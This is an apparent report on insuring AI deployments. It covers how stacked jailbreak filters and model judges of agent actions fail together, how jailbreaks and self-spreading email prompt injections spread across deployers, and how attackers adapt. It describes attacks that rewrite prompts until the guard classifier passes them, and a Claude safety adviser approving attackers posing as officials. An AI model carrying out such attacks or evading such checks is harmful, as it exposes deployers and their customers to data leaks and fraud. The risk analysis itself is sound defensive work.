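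The second quantity produced a correlation of exactly 1.000 between the improbable-text filter and one of the probes. Neither blocked any of the 800 shared prompts, so both passed on the model's own replies. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the model's own reply to at least 770 of the prompts. Without a comparison against the model without safeguards, a tester could have mistaken inactive filters for filters with the same weakness.

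To measure the third quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all the safeguards together. They compared the result with a prediction based on the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed when tested separately.

| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Best single safeguard | Predicted from separate tests | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard classifier | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
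| All seven safeguards | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The six safeguards together did better than the best of them, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. Multiplying the six attack success rates would have given an even more misleading prediction of 14%, because the bare model resisted 26% of the attacks on its own, and multiplication counts that resistance again for every safeguard, including those that did nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

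With all seven safeguards, the differences are too small to separate from chance, and the guard classifier provided nearly all the protection. How well it worked depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second family of attacks, in which another language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. The guard let through 3% of the first family and 19% of the second, although the second used a median of 24 tries per request, compared with 720 for the first. The guard flagged the first family's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, but the rewriting model changed the request itself until it looked harmless. An insurer that had priced the guard on the first test would have underestimated the frequency of successful attacks from the second family by a factor of about six.

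The extra safeguards also blocked legitimate requests. Vicuna refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts with no safeguards, 26% with the guard classifier alone, and 83% with the full stack. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the expected figure for the full stack was 60%. Thesttack exceeded this because it refused 23 prompts that no safeguard refused by itself, as some safeguards alter the prompt or reply that others then examine. No retailer could run an assistant that refused so often, so a very low attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

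On Llama-2, the stack of six again let through more attacks than predicted, 6.3% compared with 1.3%. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of that result even if the true success rate were 1%. Strong defences leave too few failures to estimate a correlation from, and these are the cases where multiplying the layers' failure rates can be furthest off. Both models date from 2023 and the attacks were single prompts, so these percentages should not be used to price risk for a current system.

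### Rules and model judges on agent actions

The retailer's assistant can also issue refunds and search records, and a deployer can check each of these actions before it happens. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five such checks on 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran every check on the same prepared cases, with no adaptive attacker.

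Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to miss about six of the same actions, or 1.1%. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 13.4%. Seven actions, or 1.3%, were missed by both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Of the 59 harmful actions that one judge missed, the other also missed 29 (49%), although it missed only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. The rules missed seven of the 59 (12%), about their usual rate.

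Yang converts these results into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent defences that would produce the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates (for two defences, the square root of their product), then

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, the measure is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent one would have. For the rules and the judge, it is 2.1. When two defences' misses overlap as much as possible, the measure is 1 if their miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. A value of 1.8 may therefore mean near-independence for one pair and almost complete overlap for another.

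The result also depends on whether actions that a check sends to a human for review count as caught or missed. Yang reports both versions, and the stricter one counts them as missed.

| Defences | Multiplication-equivalent layers, review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
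| Rules and four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The choice of definition made little difference to most pairs but a large difference to the judge GPT-5.5, which sent 47 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% under the first definition and 9.8% under the second. An insurer should use the first only if the deployer has human reviewers who reliably stop the harmful actions sent to them.

Under either definition, four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent defences. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Under the stricter definition, pairs combining a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one of the other four were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 independent defences, about the same as pairs from a single company.

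The result for the rules is encouraging but less certain. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test could not establish independence. Developers had also tuned the rules on some of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a separate set about cloud services, which they did not cover. Every check missed most cases in a set of code snippets from another research team, and there the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An attacker who knows the rules can also word an action so that none of them matches.

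Language models sometimes fail more independently than these judges did. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replayed 149 recorded attacks against teams of AI agents running a simulated nuclear control room. It tested four models, using one for the whole team each time. Each model failed in 9% to 12% of the attacks. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. If the failures were independent, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one model and practically none would defeat all four. The models therefore failed roughly independently, though Lee and colleagues call the failures nearly disjoint. Their failures may have been less correlated than the judges' because each attack took several messages and depended on how the agents responded, whereas Yang's judges all read the same short text.

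### What the error costs

If severity stays the same, an error in the joint miss rate becomes an equal error in the expected annual loss.

Suppose attackers cause the retailer's assistant to propose 100 harmful actions a year, and each one that goes ahead costs $10,000. The table uses Yang's miss rates and counts actions sent for review as caught.

| Defences | Expected annual loss if misses are independent | Expected annual loss at the measured rate |
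|---|---|---|
| One judge | | $105,400 |
| Two judges | $11,100 | $51,800 |
| Rules and one judge | $14,100 | $12,500 |

For the two judges, assuming independence understates the expected loss by a factor of 4.7. It could also lead the retailer to buy the wrong defence. If a second judge costs $70,000 a year, it looks worth buying under that assumption, because it would save $94,300. At the measured rate it would save $53,600, which is less than its cost, while the rules would save $92,900.

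The 1-in-100 annual loss rises too, though by a smaller factor. Assuming a Poisson number of losses, the retailer would have no loss in 33% of years and a 1-in-100 annual loss of $40,000 if misses were independent. At the measured rate, it would have no loss in only 0.6% of years and a 1-in-100 annual loss of $110,000.

Assuming that judges fail independently causes a larger error when there are more of them. Under the stricter definition, multiplying the miss rates of all four judges gives 0.028%, but 3.4% of the harmful actions got past all four, about 120 times as many. The expected annual loss would be $33,900 instead of the predicted $280. An insurer that gave a discount for each additional judge could charge almost nothing for a substantial risk.

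### What another defence is worth

A defence's value depends on how many attacks it catches that the others miss. If the first defence misses a share p₁ of attacks, adding a second reduces the joint miss rate by

p₁ × (1 − chance that the second misses an attack that the first has missed)

The second defence's overall miss rate does not appear in this formula, and Yang shows how misleading that rate can be. Adding a pack of cloud-specific rules cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter definition. But every combination of three judges already caught all the additional harmful actions these rules caught, so a deployer with three judges would have gained nothing from the pack. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions when used alone, but caught a few that three judges had missed.

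Yang also compared adding the full set of rules with adding a fourth judge. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that the group missed and the added defence caught. Under the stricter definition, the rules caught 86 in total and the fourth judge caught 22, although the two had similar miss rates when tested alone. If review counts as caught, the totals are 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge.

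Improving a defence can make it more like the others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which Littlewood co-wrote, examines this trade-off in redundant programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. The same could happen if a deployer tunes its input and output filters on one list of known jailbreaks. Both filters would block more of the listed attacks, and attacks missing from the list would make up a larger share of those that still get through.

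Some defences do not overlap because they address different kinds of loss. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a refusal filter and a set of usage limits on simulated chat services. The filter stopped all the jailbreaks in the test but none of the attempts to obtain sensitive data or run up computing costs, which the usage limits stopped. An insurer should therefore calculate the expected loss for each threat separately and add the results, rather than multiply the two miss rates. The limits stopped the data attacks only because these needed several requests in quick succession, so a slower attacker might have succeeded. When Maiorano reworded the attacks, the share of jailbreaks the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points, while the limits worked as well as before.

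Adding a defence can still reduce expected loss when failures are correlated. The formula gives a positive gain whenever the second defence catches anything that the first misses, and Yang's second judge halved the expected loss despite the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that correlation "shrinks that gain without removing it".

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found gains from combining defences across a wider range of attacks. Two guard models that check the chatbot's replies, Llama Guard and WildGuard, reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when used alone and by 83.7% together. If they had failed independently, the combined reduction would have been about 90%. Adding two more output guards to the pair raised the reduction only to 87.6%. Adding two input guards instead raised it to 94.6%, but lowered the measured quality of ordinary answers by 7.8%. Luo and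 Han chose attacks that had succeeded against undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

The gain from adding a defence can still be too small to justify the cost, as with the pairs of safeguards that did no better than the stronger safeguard alone. A deployer can measure the gain by attacking the complete system with and without the proposed defence and recording which attacks each version stops.

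### Side effects of defences

Some defences reduce one risk but increase another, whereas all of these calculations assume that a defence at worst does nothing. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models that developers had modified to make them safer, fairer or better at protecting privacy, and measured how each change affected the risks it was not meant to address. Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a statistically significant increase in another risk and 45 showed a decrease.

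In one case, training a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests made it 60% more likely to reveal email addresses under an attack designed to extract them. The researchers found no change when they asked for private information directly, so an ordinary safety check would have missed the problem. If a measure against jailbreaks raised the retailer's leak rate by 60%, its expected annual loss from leaks would rise from $71,000 to about $114,000, which could outweigh the savings from fewer jailbreaks. The 60% figure may not apply to the retailer, because the Mistral model had memorised the addresses during training, while the retailer's assistant looks up its records. Meng and colleagues also studied only changes to the models, not external filters or access controls.

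How well an external defence works can depend on the model it protects. In the simulated control room, Lee and colleagues tested a set of ten guardrails, such as requiring two agents to approve important actions. With the guardrails on, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 20.2% when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the guardrails did harm.

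The contrast was greater for an additional safety adviser, an agent running on the same model as the rest of the team. With all the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as managers or officials that the GPT adviser had vetoed. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions. Chance could again explain the increase for Claude, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two models.

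An insurer therefore cannot offer every deployer the same discount for using a given guardrail product. The discount has to be based on tests of the product with the deployer's own model, and those tests no longer apply if the deployer switches models during the policy period.

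## Whether losses at different deployers and at different times are independent

Losses that coincide at many deployers can make an insurer's worst years far worse without changing its average loss, whereas defences that fail together at one retailer raise that retailer's expected loss. Coinciding losses across deployers are called accumulation, and AI deployers are prone to it because many rely on the same few models, tools and protocols. The compound Poisson model used so far rules out accumulation because it assumes that no loss makes another more likely.

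### How one cause reaches many deployers

Deployers can suffer losses together because they share a component, because their separate components have the same weakness, or because an attack spreads from one system to another.

Deployers share components such as Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a vulnerability that affected all Agentforce agents and could have let attackers obtain companies' customer records. According to the paper, security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities of this kind, and few led to large-scale attacks.

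A shared component can also become unavailable. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026 and became unavailable three days later. It returned on 1 July with new guardrails, after weeks of negotiation with the US government. Any company that had moved its assistant to Fable 5 in those three days lost the model at the same time as every other customer.

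Deployers with no supplier in common can still share a weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings worked for 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. A jailbreak developed on one model can therefore work on a competitor's, but an insurer cannot assume that it will.

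In a laboratory in 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that an attack could spread from one AI email assistant to another. They wrote an email with instructions that made an assistant leak personal data and copy the instructions into the emails it sent. Each assistant that processed one of those emails could then do the same.

The remedy for correlated losses depends on what causes the correlation. The supplier of a shared component can repair it for everyone at once, and a deployer can protect itself against an outage by keeping a second supplier. A second supplier helps less against a shared weakness, because the same jailbreak may work on both models. Deployers can stop an attack that spreads only if they isolate infected systems faster than those systems infect others.

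Losses can also rise together without any attack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that one court ruling can increase what many deployers owe, and that unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

### A thousand deployers

In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year, and its 1-in-100-year loss is about $18 million.

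Now suppose that each year, each deployer has only a 0.75% chance of a separate loss, but there is also a 0.5% chance that a flaw in a shared model costs 500 of them $1 million each. The average stays at about $10 million a year, because separate losses average 7.5 a year (1,000 × 0.75%) and the shared flaw adds an average of 2.5 (500 × 0.5%). The last column of the table uses a 0.3% chance of a shared flaw and a 0.85% chance of a separate loss, which also gives an average of about $10 million.

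| | Independent losses | Shared flaw, 0.5% a year | Shared flaw, 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-100 loss | $18 million | $15 million | $16 million |
| 1-in-250 loss | $19 million | $502 million | $19 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $19 million | $260 million | $164 million |

The shared flaw lowers the 1-in-100 loss because it occurs less than once in 100 years and separate losses are rarer in other years. The 1-in-250 loss is $19 million if the flaw has a 0.3% chance of occurring in a year and $502 million if the chance is 0.5%, but nobody can estimate such a small chance that precisely. The average of the worst 1% of years (the tail value at risk) changes less abruptly and includes the flaw's losses in both cases.

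The shared flaw also removes most of the benefit of insuring many deployers together. If losses are independent, the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly total is 31% of the average for 1,000 deployers and 3% for 100,000, so a large insurer can predict its claims quite closely. If a flaw has a 0.5% chance each year of causing losses at half of all deployers, the standard deviation is about three and a half times the average, however many deployers the insurer covers.

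A single deployer's loss record would not show the dependence, because the deployer's yearly chance of a loss is still 1% (0.75% plus half of 0.5%). To detect the dependence, the insurer has to compare the dates and causes of losses across deployers.

### Models in which losses arrive together

Actuaries have several alternatives to independent Poisson arrivals. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) matches them to the source of the dependence. The paper calls a risk systematic if it comes from something companies share, such as the same software, and systemic if it comes from contagion or from companies and attackers reacting to one another.

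**Common shocks.** The thousand-deployer example is a common-shock model. Each deployer has its own losses at its own rate, and shared events also cause losses at a group of deployers at once. This suits a catastrophe model well, because a shared flaw affects a list of deployers just as a simulated storm affects a list of properties. Awiszus and colleagues describe a version by Zeller and Scherer in which every attack has a strength and a set of affected companies. Zeller and Scherer had not yet fitted it to real data.

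**Cox processes.** In a Cox process the rate of losses is itself random, and losses are independent once the rate is known. The rate might rise at every deployer when attackers discover a new type of jailbreak, without any two losses happening on the same day. If Λ is the random rate for the year, the number of losses N has

Var[N] = E[Λ] + Var[Λ]

If losses occur independently at a fixed rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, and its variance equals its mean. If the rate changes from year to year, the variance of the rate is added to this. Suppose an insurer expects ten losses a year on average, but the rate is 5 in half of years and 15 in the other half. The variance is then 10 + 25 = 35 instead of 10, and the number of losses exceeded in at most 1% of years rises from 18 to 23.

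**Hawkes processes.** In a Hawkes process each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In a common version the rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

where λ₀ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times Tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by m, and the increase fades at speed δ. On average an event directly triggers m/δ further events, a number known as the branching ratio. With a branching ratio of 0.5, each background event leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 events in total. At a ratio of 1 or more, the expected rate grows without limit.

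Clusters make the yearly count of losses more variable. If clusters last much less than a year, the variance is roughly the average count divided by (1 − branching ratio)². For an average of ten losses a year and a branching ratio of 0.5, the variance is about 40, compared with 10 if losses were independent.

**Epidemic models.** A Hawkes process describes a rising rate of attacks but not which companies remain to be infected. The standard epidemic model divides companies into susceptible, infected and removed, where "removed" means that they have recovered or secured their systems. If there are N companies in total, S of them susceptible and I infected, then

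new infections per day = β × S × I / N
removals per day = γ × I

The ratio β/γ is the number of others that one infected company infects when nearly everyone is still susceptible.

Suppose that each infected email assistant infects one other every four days, and that its owner takes five days to clean it. Each infected assistant then infects 1.25 others on average at first, and an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 37% of all assistants. If cleaning takes 3.2 days instead, the average falls to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one assistant reaches five on average before it dies out. Cleaning assistants less than two days sooner can therefore reduce a catastrophic loss to a few claims. The model assumes that every assistant is equally likely to contact every other, which is unrealistic when most of a company's email stays inside the company.

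### What fits to cyber attacks have found

Records of ordinary cyber attacks give reasons to drop the independence assumption. Awiszus and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of data breaches by Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, which found autocorrelation: the number of attacks in one period helps to predict the number in the next. They also cite evidence that firms with more frequent hacking breaches tend to have more severe ones, perhaps because they protect themselves poorly. This contradicts the usual assumption that the number of losses is independent of their size.

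Autocorrelation does not show that one attack causes another. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) tried to separate contagion from outside causes in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*. They fitted their models to the 2,528 attacks of 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public catalogue of cyber attacks, taking earlier attacks into account.

Using a plain Hawkes process, Boumezoued and colleagues estimated a branching ratio of 0.61, meaning that 61% of attacks were triggered by earlier attacks. They then let the publication of software vulnerabilities raise the rate of attacks too, using the US government's database, which listed about 49 relevant vulnerabilities a day. The estimated branching ratio fell to 0.36. They attributed another 29% of attacks directly to newly published vulnerabilities and the remaining 35% to the constant background rate.

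In a test on simulated attacks with a known branching ratio of 0.71, a fit that ignored outside events estimated 1.04, which would mean explosive growth in attacks, while one that included them estimated 0.69. An analyst who fitted a plain Hawkes process to jailbreaks could make the same mistake. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak and fifty people try it that week, the attacks will look contagious even though none of them caused another.

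Even 0.36 may be too high. In the fitted model, an attack's effect on the rate of further attacks halves in about nine hours, but Hackmageddon records only the date of an attack, not the hour. Some of the apparent contagion could therefore come from how the catalogue dates incidents. The number of recorded attacks also doubled between 2018 and 2022, and steady growth makes one month's count resemble the next even without contagion.

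In *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026) worked with the cyber risk start-up Citalid to fit an epidemic model to attacks by the ransomware group LockBit between May and July 2024. They applied the model to 2,929 firms in the Paris region and produced an exceedance curve for an insurer's total loss. The curve gave a 50% chance that the insurer would have to compensate losses of up to two days' revenue over a 100-day attack.

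The data did not record the size of the infected firms, so Hillairet and colleagues estimated it from the industries affected. They also had to estimate how many firms were susceptible. Their use of an epidemic model is questionable because LockBit was a criminal group that selected its victims, so its attacks could rise and fall like an epidemic without one victim infecting the next.

All these fits concern data breaches, hacking or ransomware, not attacks on language models. A comparable fit for language models would need data on when attacks occurred at many deployers, when new jailbreaks were published and when suppliers changed their models. Without the jailbreak and model-change dates, an analyst could not tell contagion from a common cause.

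### How large the accumulation could be

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* argues that dependence on a few model providers is the only new insurance problem among the 55 AI threats it examines. Unlike a hurricane, a change in a model's behaviour has no trigger outside the insured companies and no obvious scale of severity. The possible loss also has no clear upper bound, because the number of companies using each model keeps growing. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions in the study publicly offers cover for losses that accumulate across insurers.

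The study cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a supplier's mistake that affects many companies.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Kalinich co-wrote, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents. But the paper also gives reasons why a failure might stay contained. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and suppliers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so flaws do not last long. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and so gains if customers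 and investors believe that the risk is real but manageable.

In the thousand-deployer example, suppose the shared flaw causes an outage and half of the 500 affected deployers switch to a backup in time. The 1-in-250 loss then falls from $502 million to about $254 million, which is still 13 times the figure for independent losses. If the flaw leaks customer records instead, switching to a backup afterwards does not reduce the loss. Fast patching helps with leaks only if the supplier learns of the flaw before attackers have used it widely.

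Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, was less concerned in 2025. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that it argued AI alone does not create a new single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose failure would disrupt many companies. It said that CyberCube and Cyence, two leading suppliers of cyber catastrophe models, agreed, because companies did not yet use AI widely enough, or depend on it for enough of their revenue, to create one. Guy Carpenter did expect AI to make existing kinds of cyber attack more frequent and more severe. A broker earns money when insurers buy reinsurance, so it has no obvious interest in playing down accumulation.

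The argument allows for exceptions. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan, Guy Carpenter's parent company, told the same meeting that a ChatGPT outage could affect many businesses, and that a company that downloads an open model also downloads any bug or backdoor in it. He added that an attacker who can carry out 100 attacks a week instead of ten "could start to look like an aggregation". The last case is closer to a Cox process than a common shock, because the rate rises everywhere but the losses remain separate.

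The claim about how widely companies use AI has also aged quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025 alone. CyberCube itself now treats AI as a single point of failure. Laux and colleagues, who work there, divide AI losses into six event families:

1. legal exposure from an AI system's design, such as copyright and privacy claims;
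2. wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on;
3. wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself;
4. physical harm;
5. adversarial exploitation, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection;
6. failures in the supply chain, such as a compromised or withdrawn model.

They consider the sixth family among the most systemic, since one event could affect every user of a model. CyberCube sells catastrophe models and would profit from demand for a version covering AI, but Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from another reinsurance broker.

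Market share is only a rough guide to the size of such an event. A provider may supply 40% of deployers, but a flaw might affect only one version of its model, and only when the model has access to certain tools. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can detect that a company uses Claude but cannot easily determine how the company uses it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same models, cloud companies, tools and data sources. An insurer could ask its own policyholders, though their answers would soon be out of date.

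The loss record is also too short to show whether losses are independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports no known major loss from a universal jailbreak or a self-spreading injection, only demonstrations. But ChatGPT was released only four years ago, and even if such a loss had a 53% chance of occurring each year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in four years. The result in the thousand-deployer example depended on whether the annual probability was 0.3% or 0.5%, a difference far too small to detect in four years of records.

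### The record of cyber catastrophe models

Cyber insurers have had the same problem for longer and have commercial models for it, but the models' estimates differ widely. Carrier Management (2023) reported a Guy Carpenter comparison in which estimates of the 1-in-200 loss for the world's cyber insurers ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, and estimates of the 1-in-50 loss from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion. The highest estimate was about twice the lowest at 1 in 200 but more than four times the lowest at 1 in 50, so the models disagreed more about the less extreme loss.

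The models have since been updated, but Singh (2024) reported that the differences remained and that companies' revenue and industry were among the main causes. Guy Carpenter (2025) put the 1-in-200 loss for 2024 at between $20 billion and $46 billion, or between 120% and 277% of the year's premiums. It attributed part of the gap to different views of what a cyber catastrophe would look like. According to the cyber insurer Coalition, Guy Carpenter ran all three models on the same synthetic portfolio in one of these exercises, so different data on policyholders cannot explain the gap there.

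An accident in a shared component tested the models on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Within about two weeks, several firms had forecast how much of the damage insurers would pay.

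| Forecaster | Forecast insured loss | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Worldwide |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft |

The Parametrix forecast comes from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The forecast ranges overlap, but each is wide, even though the forecasters already knew what had failed. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* quoted industry sources who called the financial impact negligible. That suggests none of the forecasts was far too low, but it is too vague to show which was closest.

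The forecasts are also little help in judging whether the models had the right frequency. CyberCube estimated that its model would produce a loss of this size once every two to six years, yet it also said that the outage could be the largest single insured cyber loss in 20 years. If a loss that large had a one-in-six chance each year, the chance of going 20 years without one would be under 3%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to CyberCube, because the cyber insurance market was far smaller for most of that period and the same outage would have cost insurers less. Over five years, the chance of no such loss would be 40% at a one-in-six rate but only 3% at a one-in-two rate, so the two-year return period looks doubtful.

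The CrowdStrike outage is mildly reassuring for AI because it shows that a supplier can dominate among large companies and still cause only a moderate insured loss. Nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies were CrowdStrike customers, but Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide. CyberCube put the insured loss at 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums. A moderate loss is more likely when, as in this case, many policies pay only a limited amount for accidental system failures. A data leak might fall under a different part of the policy with a higher limit.

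Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) notes that some vendors modelled only malicious attacks, which left out accidents like this outage, and that the other vendors' accidental scenarios were not directly comparable. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* acknowledges that most modellers had treated cloud outages, widespread malware and mass privacy breaches as separate loss processes, and calls that thinking "misguided".

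The six AI event families could lead to the same mistake. Prompt injection belongs to the fifth family and a compromised model to the sixth, but if a faulty update to a shared model made prompt injection easier, the resulting losses would belong to both. An insurer that simulated the two families independently would miss the years in which one update lets thousands of separate attacks succeed.

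## Whether attack rates stay stable when attackers adapt

An insurer that uses today's attack figures to price cover for the next twelve months assumes a stable attack rate, meaning that the frequency of attacks and their chance of success will not change over that period. This assumption is riskier for AI attacks than for hurricanes, because a deployer's defences can change what attackers target.

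### Three ways a rate can move

The rate can change because the system changes, for example when the retailer gives its assistant a new tool or the supplier releases a new version of the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a new version can be safer in one respect and no safer in others. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as explosives or hacking. Experts assembled attacks that included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

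Insurers can allow for a change if they know its date and size. Awiszus and colleagues describe a Poisson process whose rate varies over time. The expected number of losses is the area under the rate curve over the policy period. If the retailer averages 0.2 leaks a year until an upgrade on 1 July and 0.6 a year afterwards, it should expect 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 leaks that year. Hurricane modellers make the same kind of adjustment when people build on the coast.

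A rate can also jump when somebody discovers a working attack and shares it, though it may soon fall again as suppliers block the attack. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected suppliers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. Suppose a new attack multiplies the retailer's usual rate of 0.385 leaks a year by 50 for 14 days, until the supplier blocks it. This adds 0.72 expected leaks, nearly twice the number expected in a normal year. If the supplier blocks the attack after three days, it adds only 0.16. Aftershocks are a loose parallel, since a large earthquake also temporarily raises the rate of others.

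Finally, attackers may be adaptive adversaries, meaning that they observe defences and change their method, effort or target in response. Natural catastrophes have no equivalent, since stronger shutters reduce the damage to a house without affecting the number of storms. A retailer that installs a filter, however, may then receive more attacks, fewer attacks or different ones.

Logs can help an insurer tell these causes apart. A change in the system should produce a sudden change in the attack rate on the date of the new version, and a shared attack should produce a burst of similar prompts at many deployers within days. Attackers' response to a defence starts after one deployer installs the defence, and part of that response may appear only in other deployers' logs.

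### When an attack is worth trying

In a simple model of the attacker's choice, an attacker makes an attempt if

p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a successful attack on the retailer's assistant is worth $500 to the attacker. If one attempt in ten succeeds, an attempt gains $50 on average, so it is worth making at any cost below $50. The retailer then installs a defence that cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, and the average gain falls to $5. An attacker who spends $20 worth of time writing each attempt by hand will give up. One whose software makes an attempt for ten cents will carry on.

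The attacker with software may also try more often. Someone who wants a single copy of the customer database stops after the first success. That takes ten attempts on average at a 10% success rate and 100 at a 1% rate, so the expected cost rises from $1 to $10, which is still trivial compared with $500.

The table shows how much the defence saves under different attacker responses, if the retailer initially faces 100 attempts a year and each successful attack costs it $10,000.

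| Attackers' response | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 100 | 10% | $100,000 |
| Attackers do not respond | 100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| They try ten times as often | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 |
| Nearly all go elsewhere | 2 | 1% | $200 |

A laboratory test would measure the same 1% success rate in all three cases with the defence. In an intermediate case, where attackers try three times as often, the expected loss falls by 70%.

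When attackers go elsewhere, someone else may bear the loss. If the 98 missing attempts go to a neighbouring shop where one in ten still succeeds, and a success costs the same there, the neighbour's expected loss rises by $98,000. The retailer saves $99,800, but an insurer that covers both shops saves only $1,800. That insurer would lose money if it gave the retailer a discount of the full $99,800.

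Attackers can go elsewhere only if another target offers them the same thing. Someone who wants harmful text can take it from any model that will write it. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and warn that attackers stopped by one model could "shop around" for another. A fraudster who wants customer records can often get them from another shop. But someone who wants one particular customer's address, or has a grudge against a particular shop, has no substitute and is more likely to keep trying.

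The model also assumes that attackers know their chance of success. In practice they learn about a new defence by failing against it, so the number of attempts may take weeks or months to settle. A quiet first month after installation is therefore weak evidence that the defence has lowered the rate for the rest of the year.

### Success rates when testers adapt

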